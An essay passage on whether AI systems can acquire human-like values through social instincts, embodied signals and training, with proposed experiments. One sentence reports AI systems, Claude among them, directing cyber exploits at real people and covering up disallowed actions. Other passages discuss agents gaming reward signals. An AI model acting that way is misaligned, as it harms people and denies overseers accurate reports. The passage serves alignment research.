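The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this was an easy test because Kutasov and colleagues used training environments that target harmlessness. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. They also found that a model's answers depended on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so it hadn't fully adopted the character they were teaching.

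Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training data worked badly, but a model that passes one unfamiliar test may still fail another.

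Byrnes doubts that brain-like AGI could pick up values this way. A language model imitates human writing because its training makes it do so, whereas people imitate others because they want to, for example when the popular kids start skateboarding. Byrnes traces that wish to social instincts. Even in kind cultures, it occurs to people to be mean, and whether they choose kindness each time depends on what they want. An AI that learned as people do would therefore need something that made it want to be kind.

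### What a body wants

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that even an AI that perfectly understood what people say and choose would miss many of their values, which he calls embodied values. For example, the body regulates its blood sugar, fights off early cancers and supports a pregnancy through processes that the brain doesn't represent. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight, and by his count an AI aligned only with brains would leave about 99% of the body unrepresented.

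Miller imagines an AI assistant for a girl with anorexia. She says she is overweight and shouldn't eat today, while her body shows signs that her heart may soon fail. An AI that listened only to her would help her skip lunch. Miller thinks that alignment may require medical sensors and a detailed understanding of the body's adaptations, and that people should postpone general AI until they have that understanding.

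It's a stretch to call all of this "values". Miller himself points out that a thermostat also keeps a temperature near a set level. In rheumatoid arthritis the immune system attacks a person's own joints, and nobody wants an AI to help it. Miller lets the brain overrule the body in some cases, such as when a terminally ill patient has refused further treatment, but somebody has to decide between them, because the body's organs can't.

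Miller's argument is also about what an AI should protect, not what it needs to feel. A doctor can look after a patient's kidneys without feeling what the patient feels, and an AI can learn from the same textbooks. But his examples do count against substitutes that measure only how people feel. Carbon monoxide can make someone drowsy without alarming them. A cheap gas detector would catch the danger, but an AI rewarded for people's apparent contentment would have no reason to open the window.

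### Kind parents and alien levers

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, criticizes the idea that raising an AI in a loving family would make it kind. He compares this to a science-fiction captain taking a lever from the bridge of a captured alien ship that can fly through asteroids and installing it on his own ship. The lever worked only because of the machinery behind it. Likewise, kindness affects children because evolution gave them machinery that responds to it.

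An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic complexity than one whose coat is always thick, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a connection from that sensor to the fur. Someone who watches the coat grow may overlook this mechanism and think the cold alone is responsible. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind when people treat it kindly is harder to build than one that is always kind, so anyone who can't build an AI that is always kind can't build the conditional version either.

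On this argument, a smile classifier also has no effect by itself until something turns smiles into concern. Byrnes agrees, noting that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes and that these attempts often end with someone losing a limb. He would install social instincts in an AI before considering its upbringing. With the right instincts in place, he thinks a loving family would probably work, though he is skeptical that an AI would need one.

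Yudkowsky's other main example has held up less well. He wrote that the word "apple" in an AI's database is only a lever, because the program has none of the machinery that people use to recognize, handle and eat apples. Language models have since learned much about apples from text, and they may have learned some of the machinery for responding to kindness too. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models that had first trained on different documents about how they should behave adopted different values after identical fine-tuning. Yudkowsky would predict that the same fine-tuning would affect different models differently, but here the difference between the models came from documents, and nobody had to write it line by line.

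In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky says that AI training can't reproduce the complicated mechanisms that raising a child sets off. He thinks we wouldn't be saved even if one or three of them worked exactly as they do in children. The comparison with fur doesn't support such a strong claim, because it shows that kindness needs machinery but not how much. Danziger's patients suggest that people can lose one component and still care about others, although nobody knows how many more they could lose.

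### Leaving drives out

Besides a new sensor, Byrnes would have developers leave out the instincts behind schadenfreude, rage and lust for power. He thinks the circuits for schadenfreude and compassion are separable, so developers could turn down schadenfreude and turn up compassion. He expects side effects, though there may be workarounds, and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". In other cases the good and bad parts of an instinct may be inseparable.

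Cannell thinks that fairness, justice and revenge probably all come from one anger circuit combined with an understanding of other minds. If so, an AI without anger might also have no sense of injustice. His theory makes human drives easier to copy, because there are few of them, but harder to edit, because each one supports several values. Byrnes's thirty or so reactions would be much harder to copy, but a developer might delete one and do less damage to other values.

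Anger seems useful. In a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, groups could contribute money to a shared project. Contributions rose when members could pay to fine those who gave too little, and people said that freeloaders made them angry. An AI without anger could still report a fraud out of sympathy for the victims. But it would also sympathize with the fraudster, who might be about to lose his house, so it would need something other than sympathy to decide whether to report him.

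### Getting the balance right

Small errors in the strength of a drive can reverse what an AI does. Suppose an AI notices a serious flaw in a manager's plan. Telling her will disappoint her, which lowers the AI's Sympathy Reward by 4 points, but she will respect it for speaking up, which raises its Approval Reward by 5 points. The AI gains 1 point overall, so it tells her. If the developers had made Approval Reward a quarter weaker, it would rise by only 3.75 points and the AI would lose 0.25 points overall, so it would say nothing.

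Copying the exact strengths of human rewards wouldn't solve this, because bodily needs limit how far people pursue everything else. Suppose a volunteer gets 3 points of approval for each hour of work, while tiredness takes away 1 point in the first hour, 2 in the second, and so on. The two cancel out in the third hour, so she stops before the fourth. An AI with the same approval reward and no tiredness would keep going. This would be welcome in an AI nurse but alarming in a system that wanted to be admired. A designer might have to make the reward for approval level off, or add some counterpart to fatigue.

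A developer couldn't easily tell from an AI's abilities that the balance of its drives was wrong. Byrnes points out that psychopaths, autistic people and neurotypical people differ enormously in the strength of their social drives, yet all three groups include smart, competent people. He also worries that competition would push developers to replace generous AIs with selfish ones.

### Learning faster than people react

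A comedian sees the audience's faces about a second after a joke. An AI that acts 100 times a second would take 100 actions in that time. Temporal-difference learning discounts a reward k steps away to γᵏ of its full value. If γ is 0.9 and the agent acts once a second, the joke gets credit for 90% of the laugh's value. At 100 actions a second, it gets credit for about 0.003%. Raising γ to 0.999 brings the figure back to 90%, but the other 99 actions then get similar credit, and the AI needs many more laughs to learn which action caused them.

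A predictor could fill the gap by estimating the audience's reaction immediately. But if it made an estimate after every action, the AI would receive a hundred of its own guesses for every real reaction. If the AI were wrong about what people find funny or hurtful, it could act on that mistake many times before anyone could correct it.

The same mismatch affects an AI's upbringing. An AI that learned 100 times as fast as a child could watch 20 years of video in 73 days. But people can't talk 100 times faster, so a single copy could have at most 73 days of conversation in that time. Approval Reward depends on live conversation, so the AI's speed would shift the balance toward sympathy. Developers could run 100 copies, have each talk to a different person, and combine what they learn. That would restore the amount of conversation, but the AI still wouldn't have known anyone for longer than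 73 days.

The order of events also changes. Children get years of social rewards before they can do much harm, whereas a language model has read about fraud and torture before anyone replies to it. A late trigger may not work as well, since Harlow's infant monkeys that first met a cloth mother at eight months got much less comfort from it than those that had one earlier. An AI that already had plans might also treat a new reward as an obstacle or as something to exploit. But an AI that starts late has better concepts to attach the reward to, such as an idea of harm that includes pension fraud, which a toddler's does not.

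### Experiments that could decide

Simulated agents would allow a fairly direct test of whether the original triggers matter. Each agent would have a virtual body, a partner that sometimes gets hurt, and a version of Byrnes's circuit that makes the partner's apparent distress unpleasant. Three groups would differ only in how the circuit learns what distress is:

- With original triggers, it learns from damage to the agent's own body.
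- With substitute triggers, it learns from a classifier that labels the partner's expressions.
- With scrambled triggers, it gets the same number of distress signals as the first group, but at random times.

The scrambled group is necessary because an agent can be helpful for reasons unrelated to the content of its reward, as Yoshida and Man found with their untrained decoder. Their results also varied a lot between runs, and halving the width of the confidence intervals would take about four times as many runs.

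After training, the researchers would separate the signal from what it stands for.

| Test | An agent that cares about the partner | An agent that cares about the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is hurt but its face is paralyzed | Helps | Ignores it |
| A recording shows the partner crying, and the agent has seen that it is unhurt | Ignores it | Tries to stop the crying |
| A button changes the partner's expression without helping | Leaves it alone | Presses it |
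| A poison harms the partner in a way absent from training | Learns to help | Helps only if the poison changes its expression |

If only the first group passed, an agent's having its own body would seem to matter, at least for agents of this kind. If the first two groups did equally well and the scrambled group failed, developers could replace the triggers as long as the substitutes carried the right information. If all three did equally well, the triggers would matter little, and a more general explanation like Cannell's would look more plausible.

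Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Yoshida and Man compared trained and arbitrary readings of a partner's need, but no action in their worlds could change the expression without changing the need. Prasad and colleagues and Wehner and Fritz replaced outside judges with probes, but they targeted false claims and toxic language, and their models had no bodily trigger for comparison. Harlow and Mason followed monkeys with substitute mothers for years, but they couldn't change one signal while keeping the rest of an animal's life the same. Li and colleagues kept the fine-tuning the same, but they varied documents rather than drives. None of these studies combines original, substitute and scrambled triggers with tests like those in the table.

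Li and colleagues' method could also show whether text about the body contributes to a model's values. One group of models would read documents that explain why cruelty is wrong by describing what it feels like to be hurt. Another would read documents of the same length that justify the same rules by appeal to law and reputation. A third would read the explanations matched to the wrong rules. After identical fine-tuning, all the models would face a case where someone suffers in a way that no rule mentions and nobody would ever find out. A stronger test would remove descriptions of pain from everything a model reads, but researchers would have to train the model from scratch, and the descriptions would be hard to remove because they appear in almost every novel.

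Researchers could also use the simulated agents to test the other changes. They could vary the strength of the social reward, delay the partner's expression by 1, 10 or 100 steps, or introduce the reward only after an agent had mastered its world. They could also switch off the reward after training, let learning continue, and record how long each behavior lasted. If the agents are like Solomon's dogs, they will keep avoiding actions that used to hurt their partners long after they have stopped bringing their partners food.
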